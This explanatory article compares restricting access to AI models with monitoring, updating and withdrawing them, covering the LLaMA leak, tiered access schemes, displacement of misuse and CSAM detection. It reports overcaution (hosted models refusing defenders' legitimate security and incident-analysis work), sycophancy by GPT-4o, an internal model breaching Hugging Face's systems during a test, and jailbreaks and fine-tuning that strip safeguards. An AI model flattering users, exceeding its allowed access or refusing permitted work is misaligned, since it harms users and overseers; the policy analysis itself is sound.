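# Restricting access to AI models versus updating, monitoring and withdrawing them after release

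## Two sources of safety in a released model

A developer that releases an artificial intelligence (AI) model can limit the harm people do with it in two ways. Access restriction limits in advance who may use the model or its riskier abilities. Post-release control is the power to monitor use of the model, and to change or withdraw it, after people have begun using it. A developer can have either without the other, although public debate tends to group both under "closed" release, as opposed to "open" release. Access restriction fails when the wrong person gets access, while post-release control fails when the developer can no longer reach the copy that person is using.

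### Weights, forms of release and fine-tuning

A developer's control over a model after release depends mostly on who holds the weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. They are stored as computer files, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model, change it and pass it on.

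The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of release, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models published with their weights, training data and code. Most of what follows concerns three arrangements. A hosted model runs on a company's servers, and people use it over the internet through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, has weights that anyone may download. Gated weights go only to recipients the developer has approved, but each recipient then holds a copy.

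Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples to change what it does. People use it to adapt a model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical note-taking. It can also remove safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. This can happen without bad intent. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite research in which ordinary, harmless training data weakened a model's refusals. Some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, which can also weaken safeguards, but the company can inspect the training data and refuse the job. Filters that check requests or outputs are weaker still against someone who holds the weights, because they are separate programs that the user can leave switched off.

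Post-release control consists of monitoring requests and outputs to detect misuse and act on it, updating the model or its filters for every user, and withdrawing the model from some or all users. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI changed its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

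*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives a longer list of what a host can do: monitor use, cap the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The host loses all of these powers over any copy that someone downloads. In practice, withdrawal and access restriction often depend on each other. Revoking one person's access is a withdrawal, but it lasts only if the host can also stop that person from opening a new account, which is access restriction.

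### Where the two come apart

The table sorts four common kinds of release by whether the developer restricts access and whether it keeps control afterwards.

| | Developer keeps post-release control | Developer gives up post-release control |
|---|---|---|
| **Restricted access** | Hosted model for vetted users, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 in its early years | Gated weights, such as Meta's first LLaMA model |
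| **Little or no restriction** | Public chatbot, such as ChatGPT | Open weights, such as DeepSeek's R1 |

Almost anyone can use a public chatbot. The company may require an account, exclude children or block some countries, but it relies mainly on safeguards and on what it can do once it sees how people use the model. A developer that releases gated weights relies instead on choosing who gets them. It may vet every applicant carefully, but it has no control over the model after handing over the weights.

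On 24 February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) described a noncommercial licence and case-by-case access for academics and for researchers in government, civil society and industry, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". One week later somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread over BitTorrent, which lets users pass files directly to one another. Meta asked Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, to remove copies, and it did. Later in March the code-sharing site GitHub took down a script that downloaded the weights. These removals did not affect the copies that people already had.

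A Meta spokesperson defended the release strategy to journalists as a balance of responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, told CyberScoop in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the public yet open to every malicious actor who looked for it. His claim that the model was relatively closed is debatable, since anyone could use the BitTorrent link, but the licence still restricted people who respect licences and no one else.

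In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta. In their letter, which appears in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they argued that centralized models can be "more effectively updated and controlled" than open ones, and asked whether Meta had considered an API or a restricted environment on its own machines. Under either arrangement, Meta could have approved the same researchers, kept the weights and cancelled any stolen password. This would have limited research, because some work on how models function internally needs the weights themselves. The senators accepted that a full copy allows testing that closed systems do not readily permit, and that the extent of any abuse was still unknown. The leak is therefore good evidence that a restriction on copies can fail within days, but much weaker evidence about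 how much harm follows.

Some proposals would let a developer hand over weights and keep some control. A licence key might expire, or the weights might be encrypted so that they work only on approved hardware. Casper and colleagues judge that hardware locks would need specialized equipment and could help only in niche applications. Another technique would let users run a model in encrypted form, with inputs that only the developer can prepare. It can currently handle models with tens of millions of weights, a tiny fraction of the size of LLaMA. For now, the upper right cell of the table describes gated weights accurately.

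A single model can also move between cells. Tse and colleagues describe the release of GLM-5.3 by Z.AI, a Chinese company that co-wrote their framework. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then broadened access and offered an API, and it published the weights last. The company gave up restriction first and then control. It could have stopped at any point before publishing the weights. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

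### What open models lose

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) give the most widely used account of what makes open models different. They call a model open if its weights are widely available and closed otherwise, a division they describe as "reductive, but useful". They name five properties that distinguish open models: broader access, greater customizability, local adaptation and inference, inability to rescind access, and inability to monitor or moderate use.

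Broader access means that access is not restricted. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may set conditions on who can have the weights, but they doubt that such conditions hold, and cite LLaMA as evidence.

A developer that releases an open model loses the ability to withdraw it. The developer can work with download sites to stop new downloads, but it cannot revoke existing copies, and users can keep sharing them against its wishes. It also loses the ability to monitor or moderate use, though not always completely. Some people run open models on their own computers, where nobody else sees the requests. Others rent general-purpose cloud machines or pay a company that specializes in running models for customers. These specialized companies know which models they are running, so the original developer could arrange for them to watch for abuse.

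The list omits updating. A developer that finds a flaw in an open model can publish a corrected version, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, it cannot guarantee that users will adopt it, whereas a host can roll out a fix to everyone. A later paper, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), repeats the five properties but separately lists updating safety filters among the powers that a host keeps.

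Customizability is what a user can do to a model, such as fine-tune it, compress it or cut parts out of it. It is separate from both sources of safety, because a model with gated weights can be fully customizable and still restricted, and a hosted model can be partly customizable and still under control. Customizability threatens the safeguards inside the model. This makes losing either source of safety more serious, since few people would worry about an unmonitored model that reliably refused harmful requests.

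Local inference (running the model on one's own hardware) is also neither of the two sources of safety. Its main attraction is confidentiality, since hospitals and banks may be unable to send their data to an outside company. It is usually the reason a developer cannot monitor a model's use, but the organization running the model still can. A hospital with its own copy, for example, can log every request its staff make.

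Kapoor and colleagues then ask how much risk these properties add beyond what existing tools make possible. They call this added risk "marginal risk".

### Structured access and practical access

Two years before that paper, Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* for combining the two sources of safety. Shevlane describes a model as both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. Structured access lets people use the tool without giving them the information needed to rebuild it.

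The arrangement needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model, for what and how. Some restrict access, such as vetting users beforehand. Others apply after release, such as monitoring users, shutting out rule-breakers, changing the rules and removing abilities that turn out to be harmful. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version, since anyone who could do so would escape the use controls. In the early example of GPT-3, OpenAI approved users and sorted their projects. Extracting keywords from a passage was generally allowed, spam was forbidden, and writing social media posts was decided case by case.

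Shevlane argues against the alternative, releasing only some of the information, on the grounds that people will know either too little to use a general tool or enough to use it for anything, including harm. Microsoft researchers tried a middle course with a chatbot called DialoGPT, whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes online. Shevlane adds that someone who shares information cannot take it back and that recipients can easily pass it on, both of which LLaMA illustrated the following year.

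Another argument for post-release control draws on the Collingridge dilemma, which Shevlane invokes in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*. This is the theory that by the time a technology's effects are apparent, it is too late to reverse them. A host can admit many users, see what they do and narrow the service if problems appear. Access restriction alone depends much more on foresight, because the developer has to guess in advance which people and abilities are dangerous.

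One objection is that all this concentrates power in the companies. Shevlane replies that open release gives each user a freedom but no say over how others use the technology, and that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. That is a fair answer about who should decide, but it does less to help people who depend on a model that its owner then retires. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies' habit of retiring closed models has made research harder to reproduce. Companies retire these models using the same power that lets them withdraw a dangerous one.

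Permission to use a model is also different from the ability to use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which is whether a model or its parts are available, from access, which is the practical means of using them. It divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and skill) and utility (for example, whether the model handles the user's language). Llama 3.1 405B is free to download, but the paper estimates that running it locally takes at least eight high-end chips, which cost about $200,000 in total, excluding servers. By contrast, a small model derived from DeepSeek's R1 runs on a personal computer.

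Practical barriers of this kind have some of the same effect as restricting access, but developers didn't choose them and can't count on them to last. One skilled team can lower them for everyone else. Tse and colleagues describe how a team that can strip a model's safeguards can publish the result for ordinary users to download. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of apps that put a simple interface on an image model. People have used these apps to make sexual images of others, and minors have been among both those making the images and the victims.

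### Why child sexual abuse material is the main test case

Such pictures are non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of real people made without their consent. Where they show a child, they are also child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organization that finds such material and works to remove it, uses "AI CSAM" for images or video of child sexual abuse made wholly or partly with generative AI. IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos in 2025 as showing realistic child sexual abuse, according to *Harm without limits* (2026). They counted 3,443 videos, up from 13 the year before. As the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions, these totals depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, so they are a poor measure of how much exists, though a rise this large is hard to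 explain by searching alone.

CSAM is illegal in most countries whatever the maker's purpose. In its tenth worldwide review, the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children found only 10 countries with no law specifically on it, although 28 others did not criminalize simple possession. The law on AI-made material is less settled. Britain bans it however it is made and however realistic it looks, while a US district court has held that the constitution may protect purely private possession. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, is still urging countries to criminalize its creation, according to KSL's *UNICEF calls for criminalization of AI content depicting child sex abuse*. The moral question is still simpler than in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers want the same help from a model, because CSAM has no legitimate use to weigh against the harm. But the models that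 produce it do have lawful uses, and restricting them also limits the people who use them lawfully.

Individuals also make this material repeatedly. The IWF reports that production has shifted from technical specialists to ordinary users. On a hosted service, every attempt is a separate request, so the company has many chances to notice a pattern and close the account. It has far fewer chances to catch someone making a weapon that needs to be built only once.

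Much synthetic CSAM comes from models already in circulation. Casper and colleagues report that modified versions of open-weight image models, such as Stable Diffusion, have become the most common tools for making it. Developers cannot monitor, update or withdraw the copies people have downloaded, and someone refused by a hosted service can use one of those copies instead.

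## How restricting access reduces misuse, and when it stops working

A restriction on access prevents harm only if the people it turns away cannot do the same thing with another tool. Their switch to such a tool is displacement, and it enters the calculation like this:

harm avoided = attempts blocked × (1 − share displaced) × harm per attempt

Suppose 1,000 people would each misuse a new model once, and a restriction blocks 900 of them. If 80% of those blocked do the same harm with another tool, only 180 people give up. Harm falls by 18%, even though the developer can truthfully say that it blocked 90% of attempts. If no equivalent tool exists, all 900 give up and harm falls by 90%.

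| Share blocked | Share of those displaced | Fall in harm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% (no equivalent tool) | 90% |
| 90% | 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 80% | 18% |
| 99% | 80% | 19.8% |
| 90% | 95% | 4.5% |

Where substitutes are plentiful, a tighter restriction achieves little. Blocking 99% of attempts instead of 90% adds less than two percentage points.

The formula assumes that every attempt is equally harmful and that substitutes work as well as the restricted model. If the 720 displaced people have to use a weaker tool and do half as much harm with it, total harm falls by 54% rather than 18%. But the people who get past the restriction are probably more determined or better resourced than the rest. If each of those 100 does ten times the usual harm and the substitutes are not weaker, the reduction drops from 18% to about 9%.

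Restricting one more hosted image model prevents little CSAM, because downloadable models already produce it. The case for restriction is stronger when only a few hosted models have the dangerous ability, as with the most advanced hacking.

### Who gets past each kind of restriction

Every other restriction depends on keeping the weights secret, since anyone with a copy can ignore the rest. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability, OpenAI tightened the model's isolation and encrypted its checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Secrecy stops people who could run or modify a model but could not build one. It does much less against states and rich companies, which can pay for their own training run or steal someone else's weights, as the law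 firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). They can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which requires only ordinary access to the stronger model's hosted version. Secrecy also doesn't protect anyone from the company itself. In July 2026, an internal OpenAI model running with reduced safeguards during a test of its hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems.

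Vetting applicants means judging who they are and why they want the model. It turns away people with no plausible professional reason, and many others never apply. But it lets through dishonest employees of approved organizations and thieves who take over an employee's account. It also turns away honest people with thin credentials, such as a volunteer who is the sole maintainer of widely used software.

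An identity check is cheaper and weaker, because it establishes who someone is but not what they intend to do. It deters people who need to be anonymous and makes it harder for someone to return after a ban. A first-time offender with a genuine passport passes easily, as does a customer who buys access through a middleman. OpenAI has run such checks on individual security researchers since early 2026, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and has since added legal declarations about permitted use. From September 2026 it also required individual members of its cybersecurity programme to log in with hardware security keys. These small physical devices make a stolen password useless by itself, but they don't prevent misuse by a member who lied on the form.

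Under tiered access, anyone can use a model for ordinary tasks, but only approved users can use its dangerous capabilities. Most customers therefore don't have to apply. But the restricted capabilities are still in the model everyone uses, and a skilled user may be able to get around the safeguards that block them.

Requiring payment keeps out children without a bank card and people acting on impulse, and it leaves a billing record. xAI, for example, put image generation in its chatbot Grok behind a subscription. Payment rarely stops a criminal who expects a profit, but it can stop defenders who can't afford access. To address this, OpenAI announced a $1 billion commitment in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* in September 2026 that includes subsidized access for organizations protecting essential services.

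Limiting access by country is the least precise of these measures. R&D World reports that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, began offering life scientists its least restricted model by inviting selected US organizations to join a programme it developed with the US government. Such a limit excludes a hospital laboratory in Nairobi while admitting a malicious insider in Boston, and a foreign intelligence service can get around it by renting access through an American front company. Country limits can also push honest users towards rivals. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that governments that fear Washington could cut off their access to American models may adopt Chinese ones.

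### One model under two names

Anthropic combines restricted access with safeguards. Its announcement of 9 November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes the two products as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos, which costs the same, is for organizations that Anthropic has vetted.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, when the safeguards flag a request about cybersecurity, most Claude applications send it to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. The user still gets an answer, but from a model that can do less damage. Security teams and life scientists whose work the safeguards disrupt can apply to one of two verification programmes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% on a set of scientific computing tasks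 and Mythos scored 75.3%, so on that test, at least, the safeguards made little difference to legitimate users.

Because both products run on the same weights, only Fable's safeguards keep the public from using much of what Mythos can do. A user who gets past them gains the restricted abilities without applying for access. The Stimson Center reports that three days after Anthropic released the first Fable model in June 2026, Amazon warned White House officials of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and that the government's response led Anthropic to take both models offline for a time.

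The pairing also shows how quickly a company may loosen a restriction. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, the first model of this class, to a fixed set of companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they could find and repair their own weaknesses first. It later added about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries. Anthropic released Fable for general use less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

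### OpenAI's access for security work

OpenAI faced a similar problem with cybersecurity, because defenders may need working attack code to check that they have fixed a flaw. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*, a user asks the default version of the model to write such code for a published vulnerability, and the model flags the request as a possible security risk. By August 2026, the leading models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

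That month OpenAI reorganized its programme, Daybreak, into two tiers for approved individuals and organizations. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around OpenAI's general models, and OpenAI recommends it to most defenders. Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI trained specifically for security work, which refuse less often. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the levels of access on a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack or bypassing a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for members of Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialized model in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

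For the most dangerous requests, the step from Blue to Red matters most. Most of the protection at the lower tier came from refusals OpenAI trained into the model, and removing the outer filters hardly changed the result. These figures measure how often a model complies, not how much harm a malicious member could do with the answers.

Access to the newest model in the programme is even more restricted. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November 2026, introduces a model for finding and validating exploitable flaws. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI released it first to a select group of approved Daybreak Red customers, with the remaining Red customers to follow. Given 1,724 known flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most internet servers, GPT-6 Cyber produced working attacks for 948, compared with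 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a large gap between two models from one company, a few months apart, suggests that restricting the newest model keeps something valuable from attackers as long as nobody else offers the same capability.

### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting access to a hosted model becomes much less useful once people can download an equivalent. How soon this happens depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its internal tests between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), the source for these figures, adds that AISI has published no breakdown by model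 for the earlier range, and that its evidence on long attacks comes from only a handful of simulated networks.

The Stimson Center cites a slightly longer estimate of six to nine months by the researcher Nathan Lambert. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, so an open-weight equivalent would arrive between August and November 2026 by AISI's range, and between October 2026 and January 2027 by Lambert's. An average lag cannot fix the date for any one ability, but the delay from a restriction of this kind is clearly a matter of months.

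During those months the share displaced starts low and climbs, rather than jumping to 100% on the day somebody publishes the weights. Moonshot, a Chinese company, opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, but recommended at least 64 specialized chips to run it. A government can assemble those at once, but a lone criminal will probably wait for a smaller version or rent the model from somebody else. Renting can be cheap. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, respectively.

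How far downloadable models lag behind the best model matters only when the abuser needs something close to the best. Commey defines a substitute as "adequate" for a particular ability, and an adequate tool may be much less capable than the best model. Downloadable models have for years been adequate for making sexual images of children, so whether the newest hosted image model leads them by four months or ten makes little difference to that abuse.

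The effect of a restriction also depends on how defenders use the time it gives them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists the results of its work on 65 open-source projects as 1,885 reported problems, 661 repairs written and tested, and 458 repairs accepted by maintainers. Some of the reports may be duplicates or mistakes, but the gap between reports and accepted repairs shows that much work remains after a flaw is found. Users are protected only once they install the repaired version.

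### A model of who is delayed

Commey's paper models this mathematically and compares four policies. Under controlled access, the developer hosts the model or admits only approved users. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model before the public does. The other two release the weights immediately, one with default safeguards and one with minimal restrictions.

Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, will look for a substitute if they cannot get a model. Defenders, who are numerous and scattered, will do the same. Opportunistic abusers mostly act only when access is easy.

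Commey assumes that under restriction, adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant chance of success from one moment to the next. If that rate is λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the probability of having a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). The baseline rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. These rates are illustrative and not estimated from data.

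With the adversaries' rate as the share displaced in the formula above, a restriction that blocks 90% of attempts would reduce harm by 90% on its first day, 56% after six months, 35% after a year and 13% after two years.

Restriction delays defenders as well as adversaries. Commey shows that if adversaries find substitutes faster, restriction gives them more time with the ability than it gives defenders, after discounting later years. Commey also calculates what immediate release would add for each group by a given date, as the model's usefulness to that group multiplied by the chance that the group would still lack a substitute, e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which it finds substitutes. With equal usefulness and the baseline rates, release adds 0.39 units of expected ability to adversaries after one year and 0.50 to defenders. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, it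 adds about 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders. Restriction is most effective against opportunistic abusers, because they have almost no substitutes and would get nearly the full benefit of release.

A defender-first window creates a real head start only if defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. When defenders deploy at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the probability of this is

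μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. With the baseline deployment rate of 2.5 a year, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time. With slow defenders (0.5) and fast adversaries (4), it succeeds only 11% of the time, and even an endless window could not do better than one in nine. Extending the window is no cure for slow patching.

Commey ranks the policies by adding up their benefits and subtracting the harm from misuse and from any lead adversaries gain over defenders. Open release also gets a one-time penalty because nobody can recall the weights. At the baseline, a defender-first window of 1.72 years ranks first, narrowly ahead of open weights with safeguards, followed by controlled access and then minimally restricted weights. When Commey varied thirteen inputs across 2,048 combinations, open weights with safeguards ranked first in 43.6% of them, the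 defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they should not be read as the odds that each policy is right. Controlled access wins in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. The trends are more informative. Controlled access wins 2.5% of cases in the quarter of the range where opportunistic misuse is lowest and 38.2% where it is highest. It wins 12.9% of cases where adversaries find substitutes fastest and 25.3% where they find them slowest.

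Two of the model's assumptions are especially questionable. Commey assumes that open release has larger general benefits, such as privacy and competition, than controlled access, and acknowledges that this is the model's most consequential structural assumption. The baseline also sets opportunistic misuse under controlled access at 4% of its level under minimally restricted release. That figure combines the effects of excluding some people and monitoring the rest, so the model cannot show how much of the reduction comes from restricting access. Commey lists six quantities that need to be measured before the model is used for a real decision, including how long adversaries take to find substitutes and how often safeguards block legitimate security work.

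### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026 the release of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, prompted talk in Washington of action against Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the government not to restrict open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that Google and OpenAI signed after first abstaining, but Anthropic did not. The signatories argued that open weights widen access to the AI economy, strengthen competition and give customers more control. On safety, they claimed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

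The Stimson Center argued a month earlier that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies, which decide who may use AI and what answers those users get. It also argued that the effort put into keeping models from bad actors would do more good if put into repairing software. The Center accepted that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but objected to treating restriction as a lasting solution.

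The best evidence for the claim about defenders comes from the attack on Hugging Face. Its response team tried to use leading hosted models to analyse records of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the records contained real attack code. The team completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran itself, which also kept the sensitive records in-house. Mishcon de Reya concludes that safeguards imposed by the seller "constrain the compliant and inconvenience nobody else". That goes too far, because safeguards also inconvenience opportunistic abusers. Hugging Face drew the narrower conclusion that hosted models should keep their safeguards and defenders should have a vetted model of their own in reserve. A vetted-access programme that worked quickly in an emergency could meet much of the same need.

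Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a post Anthropic published in late July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He added that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do little to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he maintained that open models can pose a higher risk than closed ones, because it is very hard to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them after release. These reasons all concern what a developer can do once people have the model, and none is an argument for limiting the number of users.

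Amodei agrees with the letter about access, competition and customer control, but rejects both of its safety claims as assumptions. He expects attackers to gain more than defenders, especially in biology. Instead of a ban, he proposes three measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two would work partly by lengthening the lag, so restrictions on American models would last longer. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

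Neither side wanted a ban, so the dispute was narrower than the headlines suggested. They disagree about whether defenders can use a new ability for protection as quickly as attackers can use it to cause harm. Amodei wants testing before release to settle this, but such tests mostly measure what a model can do and provide little information about how quickly a small hospital will install a patch.

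Both sides also had money at stake. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Commey notes that a company selling hosted access profits from restriction whether or not it improves security, while other companies profit from open release and leave third parties to bear the harm from misuse. These interests don't show which side is right, but they are a reason to look for evidence that comes from neither.

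### Restricting by tier

Several participants in this debate recommend some form of tiered access, with stricter conditions for more dangerous abilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes a detailed version that regulators, rather than developers, would administer. The first tier, for learning, contains deliberately limited models that anyone may download and use anonymously. The second, for research and business, requires more identification as capability rises, and some of its models may still have open weights. The third contains the most capable models, which only vetted organizations may use, for recorded purposes, and whose weights are not public.

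Four tests determine a model's tier: its capability, how independently it can act, how much damage is possible in the field where people will use it, and its declared purpose together with its safety record. The model goes in the highest tier that any test indicates, so a company cannot get a powerful system into the lowest tier by describing it as educational.

According to the proposal, tiers would not eliminate misuse, and the available measures of a model's capability are imperfect. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but becomes a poorer guide to capability as training methods improve. Scores on standard tests are unreliable when a model has seen the questions before. Letting developers classify their own models is fast but lacks independent verification, and fixed legal thresholds are slow and crude. The proposal therefore favours having independent bodies, such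 as national AI safety institutes, classify models using common criteria set by an international organization.

A more serious weakness is in the lower tiers. The proposal would keep the most capable weights private, partly on the grounds that a safety test of a released model reveals little about the versions other people make from it. The same reasoning applies to second-tier models with open weights. Someone can download one, remove its safeguards and connect it to software that lets it act alone for long periods. By the proposal's own criteria, these changes would push the model towards the third tier, but no regulator could move it there because its weights would already be public.

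None of the four tests covers whether equivalent models are already available. Restricting a model might prevent most of the harm it could enable if it has no downloadable equivalents, but almost none if it has a dozen. Yet two equally capable models would land in the same tier however many equivalents each had. A regulator could add a test for availability, but would have to repeat it whenever a new open-weight model came out.

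## How monitoring finds and deters misuse

An applicant who passes vetting can still misuse a model later, and hosts of public chatbots vet almost nobody. Hosts therefore also monitor how people use their models. Monitoring can stop a harmful act, identify the person responsible and deter others. How well it does each depends on what the host can see of the requests passing through its systems.

### One request, step by step

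When someone uploads a photograph to a hosted image service and asks for an edit, the host first checks account data, such as an email address, a payment record and any earlier violations. This data doesn't show who is using the account, and a banned user with a new email address looks like a new customer. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) acknowledges that some people evade bans this way, and describes an investigations team that looks for them.

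The host knows less about who sent a request when it comes through another company's app, because all the app's users may reach the model through the developer's single account. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* describes a safety identifier, a code that the developer attaches to each request and can trace to one end user without sending OpenAI a name. OpenAI notifies developers when it sees their users trying to generate or upload child sexual abuse material, and bans developers who fail to fix a persistent problem.

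The next step is to check the user's input. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that reads each request and refuses those that break the rules. A separate model, the monitor, then examines the text together with any uploaded pictures, because an ordinary photograph and an ordinary-sounding instruction can combine to make a malicious edit. These checks cover what the user asked for but cannot establish why, and they run before anyone knows what the image generator will produce.

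The monitor also checks the finished picture before the user sees it, so it can catch a harmful image that innocent wording produced, whether by accident or by design. It cannot detect what the user does after downloading the picture, such as altering it with another tool or using it to deceive somebody.

The host may also keep a log of requests, outputs and any flags the checks raised. It can then look for patterns over weeks that a check on a single request cannot detect. But the log covers only this host's service, and only for as long as the host keeps the data.

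A person may then review the case. At OpenAI this happens only after a classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) has flagged possible abuse, so reviewers never see abuse that the classifiers miss. Reviewers can weigh context that an image check lacks, such as the rest of the conversation, but they may still be unable to determine how old the person in a picture is.

The host's response depends on what the user did. OpenAI bans users who try to upload or generate CSAM and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American non-profit that collects such reports and passes them to the police. If OpenAI finds evidence of continuing abuse, it investigates further and sends a supplementary report for priority handling. In November 2026, it added a milder first step for attempts to find abuse material. ChatGPT interrupts the user with a warning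 and directions to specialist help, removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Repeat violations can lead to longer pauses, and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities.

### Known images and new ones

The oldest way to detect CSAM is hash matching. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing one pixel of an image completely changes an ordinary hash, so image services use perceptual hashes, which depend on how the picture looks and change only slightly when somebody resizes or recompresses it. The service compares each upload's hash with a list of hashes of verified abuse images, and treats the upload as a match if its hash is close enough to one on the list. A match is strong evidence because someone has already verified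 the original, but the service learns almost nothing about an image that doesn't match.

But hash matching only finds images that are already on a list, so it misses new ones. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) points out that this applies to new photographs of abuse as well as to synthetic material. Every picture an image generator produces is new, so hash matching is close to useless for checking a generator's output. It is still useful for checking uploads, because some users bring existing abuse material to a chatbot. It can also catch generated images that keep circulating after somebody has verified them, and NCMEC keeps a list for generated material.

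For new images, services use CSAM classifiers, which estimate how likely an image is to show abuse. Each service chooses the score above which it flags an image. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes two ways to build these classifiers. Some developers train them on real abuse material. Others avoid handling that material by combining a nudity detector with a program that estimates age, but this combination can miss abuse in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. An engineer choosing between products typically can't find out which method a vendor used.

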